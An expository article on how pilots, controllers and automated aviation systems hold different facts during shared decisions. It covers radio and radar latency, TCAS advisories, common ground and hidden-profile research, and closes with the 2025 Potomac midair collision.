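# Information inequality between pilots, controllers and automated systems in shared decisions

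## Who knows what during a flight

Information inequality means that one party to a joint decision has fewer, later or less accurate facts than another. It is always present in air traffic control. Pilots, controllers and automated systems together determine where an aircraft goes, but the pilot sits in one moving aircraft, the controller looks at a display or out of a tower window, and the equipment works only from the signals that reach its antennas. Much of this inequality is harmless, since a controller does not need to know, for example, an aircraft's engine temperatures. It matters when the missing fact is relevant to a decision both parties share, such as which of two converging aircraft should descend.

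Information can fail to get across in several ways, and fixing one may not fix another. Some information is never sent, as when a collision-avoidance computer issues a climb instruction to a pilot without sending any message to the controller. Some is sent but not received, as when two people press their transmit buttons at the same moment. Information can also arrive late, because radar shows an aircraft where it was when the beam last swept past, or be wrong, because a faulty sensor reports the wrong altitude. Finally, a listener can hear a message correctly but take it to mean less than the speaker intended. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US study of human factors in air traffic control, gives the example of Avianca Flight 052, which ran out of fuel near New York in 1990. The crew had talked to controllers about fuel, but so indirectly that the urgency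 did not come across.

### The parties and their authority

The captain has the final say over the aircraft's safety and may depart from an instruction in an emergency. Otherwise, the crew must follow its clearance, the controller's permission to use a given route, altitude or runway. *The Effect of Shared Information on Pilot/Controller and Controller/Controller Interactions* (Hansman, 1999) treats the clearance as a contract between the crew and the controller. Both sides know its terms, and they need more shared information when weather or traffic forces them to amend it.

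Controllers have authority over separation, the minimum spacing between aircraft. Tower controllers handle the runways, the taxiways and the air close to the airport. Radar controllers handle departing flights after that, first from an approach facility that covers the area around one or more airports, then from an en route centre. A radar position often has two people. One watches the screen and talks to pilots, and the other handles flight data. Supervisors frequently merge the two jobs when traffic is light. The National Research Council cites a study of 142 Canadian operating irregularities in which more than a quarter occurred at merged positions, though that share is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the time the positions were merged.

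Traffic managers and airline dispatchers also shape what the pilot and the controller have to work with, though they rarely speak to each other about a single aircraft in flight. Traffic managers manage flows of aircraft, balancing demand against the capacity of airports and airspace, and have no radio contact with pilots. In the United States, a national command centre coordinates them. Airline dispatchers prepare the flight plan and fuel load, which the captain reviews and authorises jointly with them. They also advise the crew when weather or delays disrupt the plan.

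When a pilot reports seeing another aircraft, the controller may make the pilot responsible for avoiding it, sometimes with less spacing than radar rules would require. This is called visual separation, and it was in use when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in January 2025. The controller must rely on the pilot to identify the right aircraft, and has little means of checking a report of "traffic in sight".

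### Voice radio and data link

Pilots and controllers still communicate mostly by voice, on a frequency shared by everyone in the same piece of airspace, so only one person can usefully speak at a time. If two people transmit together, their signals may cancel out and nobody receives either message. Engineers describe these calls as "blocked". In a "stepped-on" call, the stronger signal covers the weaker, and listeners can hear part of one message joined to another speaker's as a complete but false instruction. A "clipped" call loses its first or last words because the speaker began too soon after pressing the button or released it too early.

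Prinzo and McClellan (2005), in *Terminal Radar Approach Control*, measured how often radio calls between pilots and controllers are faulty. They timed 7,989 transmissions recorded during the busiest quarter-hours at five of the busiest US approach facilities, about ten hours in all. Pilots and controllers exchanged about 13 calls a minute, with an average of 1.7 seconds of silence between them. Only 178 calls had any fault, and 93 of these (1.16% of the total) led to a repeat or a request for one, which is a low rate for a system near saturation. When a tone or a voice saying "blocked" revealed a blocked call, the controller almost always repeated the message or asked for it again. But of 31 messages that lost only their beginning or end to another speaker, just five were sent again. Some of the other 26 surely did no harm, since controllers and pilots use set phrases and can fill in a missing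 word, but the recordings don't show how many left a listener missing information without knowing it.

Radio silence is also ambiguous, since a dead frequency and a quiet one sound much alike from the cockpit. Charles Drew, Andrew Scott and Bob Matchette, writing on "lost com" for a NASA safety bulletin, looked into why pilots often take a while to realise that they have lost radio contact altogether.

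A large side benefit of the shared frequency is the party line, which lets a crew learn about traffic, turbulence and delays ahead by overhearing calls to others. According to Hansman, simulator studies found this information important but unreliable. Voices also convey urgency and workload. Controllers judge how attentive a crew is from the speed and tone of its replies, and pilots can hear when a controller is busy.

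Data link replaces some radio calls between controllers and pilots with text messages. A text stays on the screen, and other transmissions cannot block it. But other crews do not overhear it, and it has no tone of voice. The systems Hansman examined also offered only a limited set of phrases for explaining a request or command, so a pilot could ask for a different altitude more easily than say why. Controllers still use voice for anything urgent, since a text has to wait until someone reads it.

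### Radar, transponders and ADS-B

Primary radar detects the echo of its own pulse from an aircraft's body, which gives position but not identity or altitude. For those, the controller depends on secondary radar, which interrogates the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies with a code and the altitude. Ground surveillance updates every 4 to 10 seconds, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation. An airliner at 480 knots covers about half a nautical mile in 4 seconds and 1.3 in 10. A computer can estimate its position between updates well enough if it flies straight, so the delay matters more when it turns or climbs. A turn or climb that begins just after one sweep does not show until the next, and may take several more to become clear.

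The altitude a transponder reports can differ from the one the crew reads. Transponders report pressure altitude, which is measured against a standard sea-level pressure of 1013.25 hectopascals, whatever the crew's altimeter setting. The EUROCONTROL guide gives the example of one aircraft at flight level 60 (6,000 feet on the standard setting) and another whose altimeter shows 5,000 feet on a local setting of 977 hectopascals. The two crews read altitudes a thousand feet apart while flying at practically the same height. Transponders also round the altitude they report to 25 or 100 feet, depending on the transponder.

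With ADS-B Out, an aircraft broadcasts its identity, altitude, speed and satellite-derived position about once a second, without needing to be interrogated. Ground stations and any aircraft with ADS-B In can receive the signal. The US rule that took effect in 2020 required ADS-B Out in most busy airspace but did not require ADS-B In, so a crew could broadcast its own position without receiving those of other aircraft. ADS-B also depends on cooperation. If a military crew turns off its civil transponder modes and ADS-B broadcast, the controller sees only a primary radar echo and other cockpits receive nothing.

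### TCAS, the conflict alert and ASDE-X

TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, typically once a second as they draw close. It gets their range from the time each reply takes, their altitude from the reply itself, and a rough bearing from a directional antenna. From successive replies it estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest, a quantity that engineers call tau:

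tau (seconds) = 3,600 × range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

TCAS divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to get a time called tau. Two aircraft four miles apart and closing at 480 knots have a tau of 30 seconds. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when tau falls below 40 seconds, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. Below 25 seconds it issues a resolution advisory (RA), which instructs them to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. The aircraft must also meet a similar test on altitude, and fixed distance limits trigger alerts for aircraft that converge slowly. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that their instructions do not conflict. TCAS alerts only the crew. It issues no RA against an aircraft that does not report altitude, or within about 1,000 feet of the ground. It also has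 no access to the crew's autopilot settings, so two aircraft correctly climbing and descending towards adjacent levels can trigger an RA.

The crew must follow an RA even against the controller's instruction, and once the aircraft departs from its clearance, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it. The controller normally learns of the RA only when the pilot reports it, and the pilot is busy. Until then, EUROCONTROL points out, controllers don't know that their own task has changed and may issue an instruction opposite to the RA. They may not be able to tell from the radar picture either, because in over two-thirds of European RAs the aircraft still had their required separation when the RA began. Some countries have introduced RA downlink, which displays the RA on the controller's screen automatically, but it arrives up to several seconds late, and the RA may have changed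 by then.

The National Research Council describes a near-collision reported by a University of Texas researcher. A Boeing 737 was climbing through 5,500 feet when TCAS alerted the crew to a small turboprop about two miles ahead at the same altitude. The controller, who had missed the conflict, pointed out the traffic and told the 737 to maintain visual separation. Immediately afterwards, TCAS instructed the crew to descend. They did so, as company policy required, but the controller was not expecting it. The turboprop passed roughly 200 feet above them.

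The conflict alert, which Europeans call short-term conflict alert, is the controller's counterpart to TCAS. It runs on the ground, projects radar tracks forward and warns on the controller's display that two aircraft have lost, or are about to lose, the required spacing. It offers no solution, so the controller has to find one, radio it to the crew and hear it read back. Crews get no direct warning. Designers want the alert to come at least 30 seconds before any TCAS resolution advisory, but after a sudden manoeuvre the advisory can come first, and the controller then starts work on a conflict when TCAS has already instructed the pilots. The two systems are independent except that both rely on the altitudes that transponders report, so an error in those altitudes can make both wrong.

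ASDE-X covers the airport surface, where TCAS gives no protection. It combines data from a surface radar, ADS-B broadcasts, and a ring of receivers that locate a transponder by comparing when its signal reaches each one. From these it produces a moving map of the runways and taxiways, refreshed about once a second, with a label for each aircraft it can identify. Software projects the tracks forward and sounds an alarm in the tower if two seem likely to meet on a runway. The controller must then radio the warning to the crew or the vehicle's driver. A vehicle without a transponder appears only as an unlabeled radar return, which is harder to track.

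The table shows the normal position for an airliner under radar control.

| Fact | Flight crew | Radar controller | TCAS | Dispatcher and traffic manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True altitude | At once for own aircraft, if the altimeter setting is right | Rounded transponder report, 4 to 10 seconds old | Own aircraft to 1 foot; others rounded, about 1 second old | Tracking feeds, later than the controller |
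| Crew intention | At once | Flight plan and clearance; changes only when the crew mentions them | None | Flight plan; the dispatcher also gets messages from the crew |
| Other traffic | By eye, on the party line and on a partial TCAS display | All aircraft in radar cover, 4 to 10 seconds old | Nearby aircraft with transponders, about 1 second old | Flows and schedules, not close encounters |
| An active RA | At once | When the pilot reports it, or within several seconds by RA downlink | At once | Usually after the event |
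| Weather | Onboard radar and the view ahead, at once | Ground radar picture, minutes old, and pilot reports | None | Forecasts, ground radar and pilot reports |
| The controller's plan | Only when an instruction arrives | At once | None | Only what the facilities coordinate |

No participant has complete information. The crew's traffic display is the easiest source to overrate. Its bearings can be off by as much as 30 degrees, most versions do not identify the aircraft they show, and its range can shrink to 5 miles in crowded airspace. Controllers have depended on pilots most for information about weather. Hansman reports an experiment in which en route controllers, whose screens showed little weather at the time, steered traffic around storms for about 20 minutes and then drew the storms from memory. Most drew the main areas, with gaps. The most consequential missing information is what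 crews intend to do. Controllers leave extra room between aircraft because they cannot be sure what each will do next, and they can sometimes reduce that spacing on final approach, where everyone knows what each aircraft will do.

### Situation awareness and what each side needs

A person can have a fact on a screen without being aware of it. This awareness is part of what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which Mica Endsley's standard definition divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A pilot who sees a light, recognises it as a converging aircraft and expects it to pass ahead has all three. A blocked radio call impairs perception. Not knowing what another party intends impairs projection but leaves perception intact, so the problem is harder for the person affected to notice.

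Two parties have shared situation awareness when they agree on the facts that their joint task requires both to have, even if neither has every fact. Endsley, Hansman and Farley (1998), in *Shared Situation Awareness in the Flight Deck-ATC System*, argue that the need for it depends on who is in control. When controllers directed traffic and pilots complied, only the controller needed the traffic picture. As equipment such as TCAS gives pilots information and grounds to act on it, pilots and controllers share control more evenly, and the need for a common picture is greatest when control is shared this way.

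One study compared an earlier analysis of en route controllers' goals and information needs with a similar one for airline pilots to find out which facts both groups need. Their top-level goals are nearly the same, which are to avoid conflicts, cope with weather and handle emergencies, but they differ in the details. Controllers assess vertical and horizontal separation separately, each against a fixed limit for that airspace, while pilots make a single judgement and did not appear to use any fixed limit. To resolve a conflict, controllers consider the effect on surrounding traffic and how many further changes the aircraft will need to return to its route, whereas pilots consider the immediate manoeuvre, the clearance and the rules built into TCAS.

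The comparison also showed what Endsley and colleagues call an "information gap" on both sides. A crew told to reach a new altitude needs to know how much time it has and how steep a change that requires, but controllers rarely indicate the time beyond a vague sense of urgency. Controllers often have poor information on the aircraft's performance and the winds it is meeting, so they cannot judge well whether it will be able to do what they have asked. They must also check separately that aircraft comply, which they tend to neglect as workload rises. When they do spot a deviation, they first ask whether the data are valid.

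These findings cover only en route flight and the goals and needs stated in the late 1990s. They do not measure how often a gap causes harm, and a tower controller's list would look different. They do show that some of the trouble lies outside the equipment, since nothing stops a controller from saying "within two minutes". Some disputes also come from different goals. When they negotiate a new route, the pilot wants the best path for one flight and the controller wants the best arrangement for many, so the two could look at identical displays and still disagree. Hansman also asks whether equal information might blur who has authority or tempt the parties to game one another.

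## Why unequal information spoils a joint decision

### What a few seconds' delay can hide

Latency is the time between an event and the moment a party can know of it, and aircraft travel far in even a short delay. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or 0.25 nautical miles a second. A 10-second radar cycle plus two seconds of processing could make the positions on the controller's screen 12 seconds old. The aircraft would then be 3 miles closer than they appear, when the usual minimum spacing en route is 5 miles. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains 400 feet in the same 12 seconds. If another aircraft above it is descending just as fast, the vertical gap between them shrinks by 800 feet, when the minimum is normally 1,000.

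While an aircraft flies steadily, software can remove most of this error by extrapolation, moving the symbol forward by the aircraft's speed multiplied by the age of the data. But extrapolation cannot allow for a manoeuvre that began after the last measurement. If the aircraft has started to turn, the error in its position is roughly:

error = ½ × sideways acceleration × delay²

An airliner at 450 knots in a 25-degree bank accelerates sideways at about 4.6 metres per second squared. After 12 seconds it is some 330 metres, or 0.18 nautical miles, from the software's estimate of its position. That error is small compared with 3 miles, but the forecast error is larger because the aircraft's heading has already changed by nearly 14 degrees. A conflict alert that projects the old track a minute ahead will be wrong by almost 2 miles, even if the aircraft stops turning at once.

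Climbs and descents matter more because vertical margins are small. If an aircraft was level at the last measurement, the software still treats it as level, and nearly all of the 400 feet stays hidden from the controller. Latency therefore does little harm in steady flight, but it is most harmful just after a crew has responded to an instruction or an alert, when the controller may be about to issue another instruction.

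### Common ground

People can allow for a delay they know about, but a mistaken belief about what somebody else knows is harder to correct. Such beliefs are the main concern of the theory of common ground. Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that parties share and know they share. If a captain and a controller both know about a thunderstorm but neither knows that the other does, the thunderstorm is not common ground, and neither can safely leave it out of a message.

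*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build common ground in conversation. An exchange is complete only when both people believe that the listener has understood what was said well enough for their purpose. Speakers look for positive evidence of this, such as a nod or a fitting answer, as well as for signs of trouble, and they want stronger evidence when the exact words matter. In British directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time. Pilots do the same by rule when they read back a clearance. A correct readback is good evidence that the crew heard the words, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the purpose and no evidence about facts that neither side mentioned.

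Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extend the idea from conversation to teamwork. They argue that partners have to predict each other reasonably accurately, and that common ground is the main thing that lets them do so. They also describe a failure that recurs in the incidents they studied. Party A believes that party B knows a certain fact, but B doesn't know it or realize that it matters, so B never asks. A takes the lack of a question as confirmation. A then interprets B's actions as if B knew the fact, and explains away the oddities until one is too big to ignore. This is worse than a gap that people know about, because they can ask for a fact they know they lack.

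Their aviation example is a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead, agreed a new route with the captain, explained why, and got approval from air traffic control. With about 30 other flights to look after, the dispatcher considered the matter closed. The next control centre rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the old one. The captain agreed, assuming the controller knew about the storms, but the controller had incomplete weather data for the area and was concentrating on north–south traffic along Florida's east coast. The old route trapped the aircraft south of the storms. It circled until fuel began to run low, and the crew flew through the weather to Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

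The reason for the new route did not reach the second controller, and neither the controller nor the captain had any cue to ask about it. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone misheard an instruction, so a readback would not have helped. Klein and colleagues, discussing a similar mix-up on the ground, doubt that reporting back does much good in general, because people can report only what they have understood. They think explaining the purpose of a request works better.

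This kind of failure can also happen between people in the same cockpit. Researchers simulated a fuel leak in one wing for an airline crew, who suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, and asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but the first officer was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

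Cases like these show that the failure happens, but not how often, and almost any misunderstanding can be made to fit the pattern afterwards. Clark and Brennan's theory also holds that people in conversation minimise their joint effort, so a speaker will take more trouble if it saves the listener more. Davies (2006) tested this by coding how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues, and found better support for the idea that each speaker minimises their own effort. If that is also true on the radio, a busy controller will tend to cut a call short even when this loses the crew more time than it saves the controller. Compulsory readbacks make sense on this view, because they require effort that people would otherwise be inclined to save.

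### Hidden profiles

People can also fail to pass on a fact even when they have every opportunity to discuss it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", decisions in which each member of a group holds different facts and the group can identify the best choice only by combining them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a simple example. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and candidate B has three merits and six faults. Three judges all know A's faults and B's merits, but each knows only two of A's merits and two of B's faults. Each judge therefore sees two merits and three faults in A but three merits and two faults in B, and prefers B.

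*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the experiment that started this line of research. Psychology students read about three invented candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had 16 attributes. The best candidate had eight good attributes, the other two had four each, and all three had four bad ones. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read only two of the best candidate's good attributes but all four of the bad ones, although the group together had every fact. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have different information.

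Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct the bias. In the groups whose information favoured one particular rival, individual support for that rival rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after. The seven divided groups that chose the best candidate all happened to include at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start.

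Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members of a group has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. The second is that people remember and argue for whatever supports the choice they already prefer. *Metacognitive Myopia* adds that group members hear the shared arguments repeatedly and do not discount them for the repetition. A similar problem occurs in aviation when one faulty transponder misleads both TCAS and the conflict alert, because the two then seem to confirm each other.

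Later research has mostly upheld the result. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups and found that groups spend much more time on facts that everyone already knows. The bias was weaker when members could show that an answer was right. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42, though it fell to 0.21 in the eight studies with objective measures such as profit or a simulation score. Performance correlated more strongly with bringing up facts that only one member held than with open discussion in general. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), three-person groups decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. A meta-analysis of 65 studies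 by Lu and colleagues (2012), cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts.

In some ways, a crew and a controller seem worse placed to share information than the students were. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups share less when their members differ from one another and when few of them could solve the problem alone, even though these groups have the most to gain from sharing. Pilots and controllers are also usually strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups try to identify a criminal suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when only one member had each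 critical clue.

The comparison is weak in other ways. The students freely discussed a matter of taste as equals, with nothing at stake. Pilots and controllers have separate roles, know that the other has different instruments, and exchange set phrases about facts that they can often check. This kind of structure helps, since groups in the meta-analysis shared more information when their discussions were structured. The hidden-profile results therefore apply best to slower decisions with several defensible answers, such as choosing a route around bad weather, where the crew, the dispatcher and the controller each have some of the information. They apply much less to two aircraft half a minute from collision, when nobody has time for a discussion. An experiment in which pilots and controllers negotiated re-routes, described in a later section, comes closer to their real work.

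### Climb or descend

Suppose two crews are on a collision course and each can either climb or descend. They are safe only if one climbs and the other descends.

| | Aircraft B climbs | Aircraft B descends |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A climbs | Danger | Safe |
| Aircraft A descends | Safe | Danger |

The crews want the same outcome and do not care which of the two safe combinations they get. But neither crew can work out from the table which way to go, and if each chose at random, they would pick the same direction half the time. Better information about positions would not solve this, because two crews watching each other on perfect displays would still need to settle who goes up.

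People can settle such a choice by agreeing on it, but here there is no time to negotiate, so the crews need a convention, a rule that both already know. "Do what the controller says" is a sound rule, since one controller can give the two crews opposite instructions, and so is "do what TCAS says", since the two TCAS units coordinate their advisories. But suppose the controller has told A to descend and B to climb, while TCAS instructs A to climb and B to descend.

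| | B obeys the controller and climbs | B obeys TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys the controller and descends | Safe | Both descend |
| A obeys TCAS and climbs | Both climb | Safe |

Following TCAS works if both crews do it, and so does following the controller. The danger comes when one crew follows each, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. If each crew independently follows TCAS with probability q and the controller otherwise, the chance of a mixture in these encounters is 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5, 18% when q is 0.9 and about 2% when q is 0.99. A mixture sends both aircraft the same way, though they may still avoid a collision if they climb or descend at different rates or one crew sees the other in time. This risk is why each crew must follow the rule that a resolution advisory overrides the controller, and be able to count on the other crew to do the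 same.

A crew in one of the dangerous cells may have reasoned well. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, use the term local rationality for the idea that people's actions usually make sense given their goals and what they know at the time, even when the result is a disaster. This is easy to forget afterwards. In experiments that Woods and Cook review, people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated what others could have foreseen, even after a warning about the bias. In another study, anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when they learned that the patient had come to harm. Accident reports need to be read with this bias in mind, because they bring together what each crew and the controller knew only separately.

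### Automation as a partner

TCAS units coordinate with each other, but they do not receive the controller's instructions to the crews. Few automated systems keep track of what the people around them know. Klein and colleagues argue that a good human partner keeps track of what colleagues have noticed, warns them when a task is getting difficult and tells them before giving it up. In 2004, they thought that no automation could fully do this. Software can now hold a conversation, but a TCAS unit still cannot get the current instruction from a controller.

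Crews also often cannot tell what the automation is doing. An airliner's autopilot and flight management computer have many modes, settings that determine what they control and how they interpret an input. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believes one mode is active but the aircraft is in another. On one type of airliner, pilots used the same display to enter either a vertical speed or a descent angle, and 2,500 feet a minute looked much like 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, 2.5 degrees is a descent of only about 660 feet a minute. Modes can also change without pilot action, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude.

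*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper prompted in part by four airline accidents involving mode problems, traces mode confusion to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding what it is doing, and predicting what it will do. These correspond closely to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but here the pilot has to be aware of the computer as well as the traffic.

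An experiment by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, which Klein and colleagues describe, shows how this can affect a controller too. Pilots in a simulator programmed an approach to one runway, with altitude limits at several points along the way. The controller then switched them to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the computer deleted the altitude limits, although these still applied. A human copilot would almost certainly have kept them. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed. Of the 14 who did, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. For a while, the controller expected the aircraft to stay within the limits and the pilot believed the computer still had them, although it had deleted them.

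Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the growing imbalance without showing the crew how much it is correcting. When it reaches the limit of its authority, the crew suddenly has to take over an aircraft that is difficult to control. A human pilot would probably have mentioned the extra effort. An alarm could warn the crew, but it is hard to time well. Crews learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too early, or have it removed, and one that sounds too late leaves them little time to act.

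### The case against sharing everything

Giving everyone all the facts would take time and attention, which are both scarce. Clark and Brennan list eleven demands that reaching an understanding makes on people, including composing a message, taking it in, waiting for a reply and repairing mistakes. These take up considerable time on a busy radio frequency. At the approach facilities that Prinzo and McClellan recorded, the pauses between calls totaled only about 22 seconds in each minute, and one extra second of explanation per call would use up more than half of that. Exchanging information can also divert attention. Klein and colleagues cite accidents in which a controller's request for information interrupted a crew's checklist, and the crew then missed a critical step.

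Sharing information takes effort in any medium, though the kind of effort changes. Clark and Brennan discuss an experiment in which tutors helped students assemble a pump. By telephone, the tutors checked that a student had found the right part before saying what to do with it. By keyboard, where each exchange took longer, they put the part and the instruction into one message. Data link should likewise lead to fuller messages and fewer checks along the way, making misunderstandings harder to correct.

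A shared display spares people from sending messages, but it does not show who has looked at it. Klein and colleagues describe a brigade commander in a military exercise who saw an important event appear on the staff's large shared screen. The commander radioed one officer to point it out, unsure whether that officer had noticed it. Klein and colleagues also argue that partners do not need identical knowledge, and that differences in training and viewpoint can improve a decision if people work to reconcile them. On this argument, a fact is worth sending when it would change what the recipient does and the benefit outweighs the interruption. The reason for the Miami flight's new route would easily have met both conditions.

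Even with the same information, pilots and controllers would still have different goals. If a shortcut would save one flight four minutes but delay three others by two minutes each, the pilot could want it and the controller could refuse it even if they agree on the figures. A better traffic display might even prolong the argument, since a crew that can see a gap has more reason to ask for it. Disputes like this need a rule about who decides, regardless of what each side can see.

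## Accident reports: pilots and controllers who held different facts

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died, 64 in the jet and three in the helicopter. The weather was good, and one controller was in radio and radar contact with both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, published its final report as *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Its investigators had recordings from both cockpits and the tower, so they could compare what the controller said with what reached each crew.

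The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the river's east bank past the airport, at no more than 200 feet. The flight tested the pilot's skill with night vision goggles. An instructor pilot in the next seat kept watch and worked the radio, and a crew chief sat behind them. The jet was arriving from the south. Most airplanes from that direction landed straight ahead on runway 1, but other planes were waiting to take off from it, so the controller asked the jet's crew to use runway 33 instead. That meant leaving the straight approach near the Woodrow Wilson Bridge, swinging right, then turning left across the river and Route 4 just before landing. In the previous year, only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals had landed on runway 33.

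The tower had combined two jobs, so one controller handled airplanes on one frequency and helicopters on another. Both crews could hear the controller, but neither could hear the other. The helicopter crew therefore did not hear the jet's crew accept runway 33, and the jet's crew did not hear the helicopter's position report. The table shows how long before the collision each event occurred.

| Time left | Helicopter crew | Jet crew | Controller |
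|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 20 s | Cannot hear the jet's replies | Accept a circling approach to runway 33 | Knows both routes |
| 1 min 57 s | Hear of a jet "for runway three three", without "circling", and report it in sight | Get no warning about the helicopter | Believes the helicopter crew has identified the jet |
| 26 s | No alert | No alert yet | Conflict alert begins |
| 20 s | Hear a question about whether the jet is in sight | Can hear the question | Has noticed that the two are converging |
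| 19 s | No alert | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" | Gets no word of the TCAS alert |
| 17 s | Miss the instruction to pass behind the jet | Can hear the instruction | Believes the crew has received it |
| 15 s | Again report an aircraft in sight | Can hear the controller approve visual separation | Expects the helicopter to keep clear |
| 6 s | Instructor tells the pilot to come left | Level the wings for landing | About to answer another airliner |
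| 1 s | No sign that they see the jet | See the helicopter and pull up | Talking to the other airliner |

### The missing word

In the first warning, the controller told the helicopter crew that a CRJ, the jet's type, was just south of the bridge at 1,200 feet and "circling runway three three". In the helicopter, this came through as "for runway three three". The crew had already discussed the tower's broken transmissions, but this one still made sense, so nothing prompted them to ask for a repeat. The controller also mentioned the circling approach in calls to the jet and to an airliner waiting to depart. The helicopter crew could in principle have heard those calls, but neither was addressed to them and reception was poor all evening.

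In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy presented the Board's full analysis to a congressional committee. According to that analysis, the instructor probably knew that traffic for runway 33 comes from the southeast, and could have worked out that the jet would cross Route 4. But this took deliberate thought, and the instructor was busy. In the 47 seconds before the warning, the instructor had reported the helicopter's position, coached the pilot on the pedals, told her when to turn, corrected her altitude and pointed out a crane. Some pilots in the same Army brigade had never encountered an airplane landing on runway 33 while they were flying Route 4. The Board says only that the word "circling" might have alerted the crew. That caution seems right, because the crew heard the runway number and did not act on it.

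### Visual separation and the wrong light

The instructor replied almost at once that the traffic was in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. Until then, the rules required the controller to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under visual separation there was no fixed minimum, and the helicopter crew decided how close to pass.

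The approval moved the decision from the controller, whose radar display identified the jet, to a crew who had to pick it out by eye from 6.5 nautical miles away. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south, roughly 3 to 20 miles away. From the helicopter, they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon, with nothing to show which was a CRJ. The brightest light was not necessarily the nearest. NTSB investigators later watched arrivals through night vision goggles from a rooftop on the Washington waterfront and had trouble telling which airplane was closest to the bridge. The Board concluded that the instructor never positively identified the jet and probably picked the wrong airplane.

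The crew's behaviour earlier in the flight supports this. When another controller warned them about a helicopter two miles away, the pilot twice asked whether the instructor could see it, and the instructor said no both times before finding it. The pilot didn't tell the controller it was in sight until 53 seconds after the first warning. With the jet, the instructor answered immediately and never pointed it out to the pilot.

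Quick answers had become a habit around Washington. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported traffic in sight before seeing it, if he knew it was too far away to be a threat. Helicopter crews knew that asking for visual separation would get them through the airspace faster. Controllers tried to approve it as early as possible, because without it they would often have had to hold helicopters and send airliners around for another approach, which would have added to their workload. Homendy notes that controllers who heard "traffic in sight" could therefore overestimate what a helicopter crew had seen and underestimate how much help it still needed. This was a failure of common ground, because crews and controllers did not always mean the same thing by the phrase.

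### "Pass behind"

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the CRJ in sight, and three seconds later told them to pass behind it. At that moment, one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which kept the crew from hearing the words "two five pass behind that". The words were not blocked on the jet's frequency, so its crew could hear them.

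The instructor replied that they had an aircraft in sight and again requested visual separation. The reply did not repeat "pass behind", and this omission was the only available clue that the crew had not received the instruction. The controller approved the request without asking for a readback.

The instructor then told the pilot to come left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking". The helicopter had drifted towards the middle of the river, and the instructor seems to have taken the controller's question as a hint to move away from the airplanes on the right, which were approaching runway 1. But the jet was coming from the left. Klein and colleagues describe people explaining away oddities in this way.

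It is uncertain how much the blocked words mattered. A crew watching the wrong airplane could have heard "pass behind that CRJ" perfectly and still tried to pass behind the wrong one. The instruction might have made them look again, but it gave no direction. The Board similarly says that if the controller had included a direction, such as "ten o'clock", in the preceding question, the instructor would have known where to search. By then the jet was outside the goggles' field of view for anyone looking straight ahead, and because it was on a collision course, it hardly moved against the background.

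### A hundred feet of altimeter error

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot limit for helicopters on that part of Route 4. The Board concluded that the helicopter's barometric altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low. If so, the crew would have seen roughly 180 feet and believed they were within the limit.

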